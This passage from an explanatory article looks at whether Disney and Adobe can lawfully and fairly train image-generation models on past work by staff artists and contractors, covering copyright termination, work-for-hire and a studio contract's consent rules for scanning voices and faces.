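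A contractor's work needs more checking, because Disney owns it only if a written agreement gives it the rights. Even then, some contractors may be able to take their rights back, because US law generally lets an artist who signed over a copyright in 1978 or later cancel the transfer after 35 years, unless the work counts as made for hire. A freelancer who signed over a design in 1990 could in principle have reclaimed the US rights in 2025. Neither Disney nor Adobe has said how they dealt with such cases, or whether they asked or paid any of the artists.

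Training a model on artists' past work can be lawful and still unfair. An employee who painted a castle in 1994 knew that Disney might build it or print it on a towel. She couldn't have negotiated over a model that learns to paint castles, because nobody was offering one. The photographer Gerald Carter makes a similar complaint about his 2018 contract with Adobe. Unlike a towel, which only reproduces the employee's picture, a model can produce new ones that Disney might otherwise have paid her or a younger colleague to paint.

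Disney could reply that it paid the artist's salary whether or not it built the castle, and took the loss when it didn't. Young Imagineers have always learned from old drawings without paying the people who made them. It would also be practically impossible to work out how much of an AI-generated lobby design comes from one 1994 painting.

The weakest of these replies is that each picture is hard to trace. Adobe pays its Stock contributors a bonus without tracing anything, and Disney could similarly pay into a fund for former Imagineers. The comparison with young artists is stronger, but Disney had to hire and pay those artists. The castle painter's salary settles who owns her painting, but not whether she got a fair price for a use that neither side had in mind.

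Under the Sony contract, the studio can't scan an artist's voice or face for use in a film without her separate written consent, and it can't make that consent a condition of her job. An animator can refuse to let the studio copy her voice for a minor character, but she has no such right over her drawings. The Guild could ask for that right in 2027, though a new contract would do little for Imagineers who have already retired.
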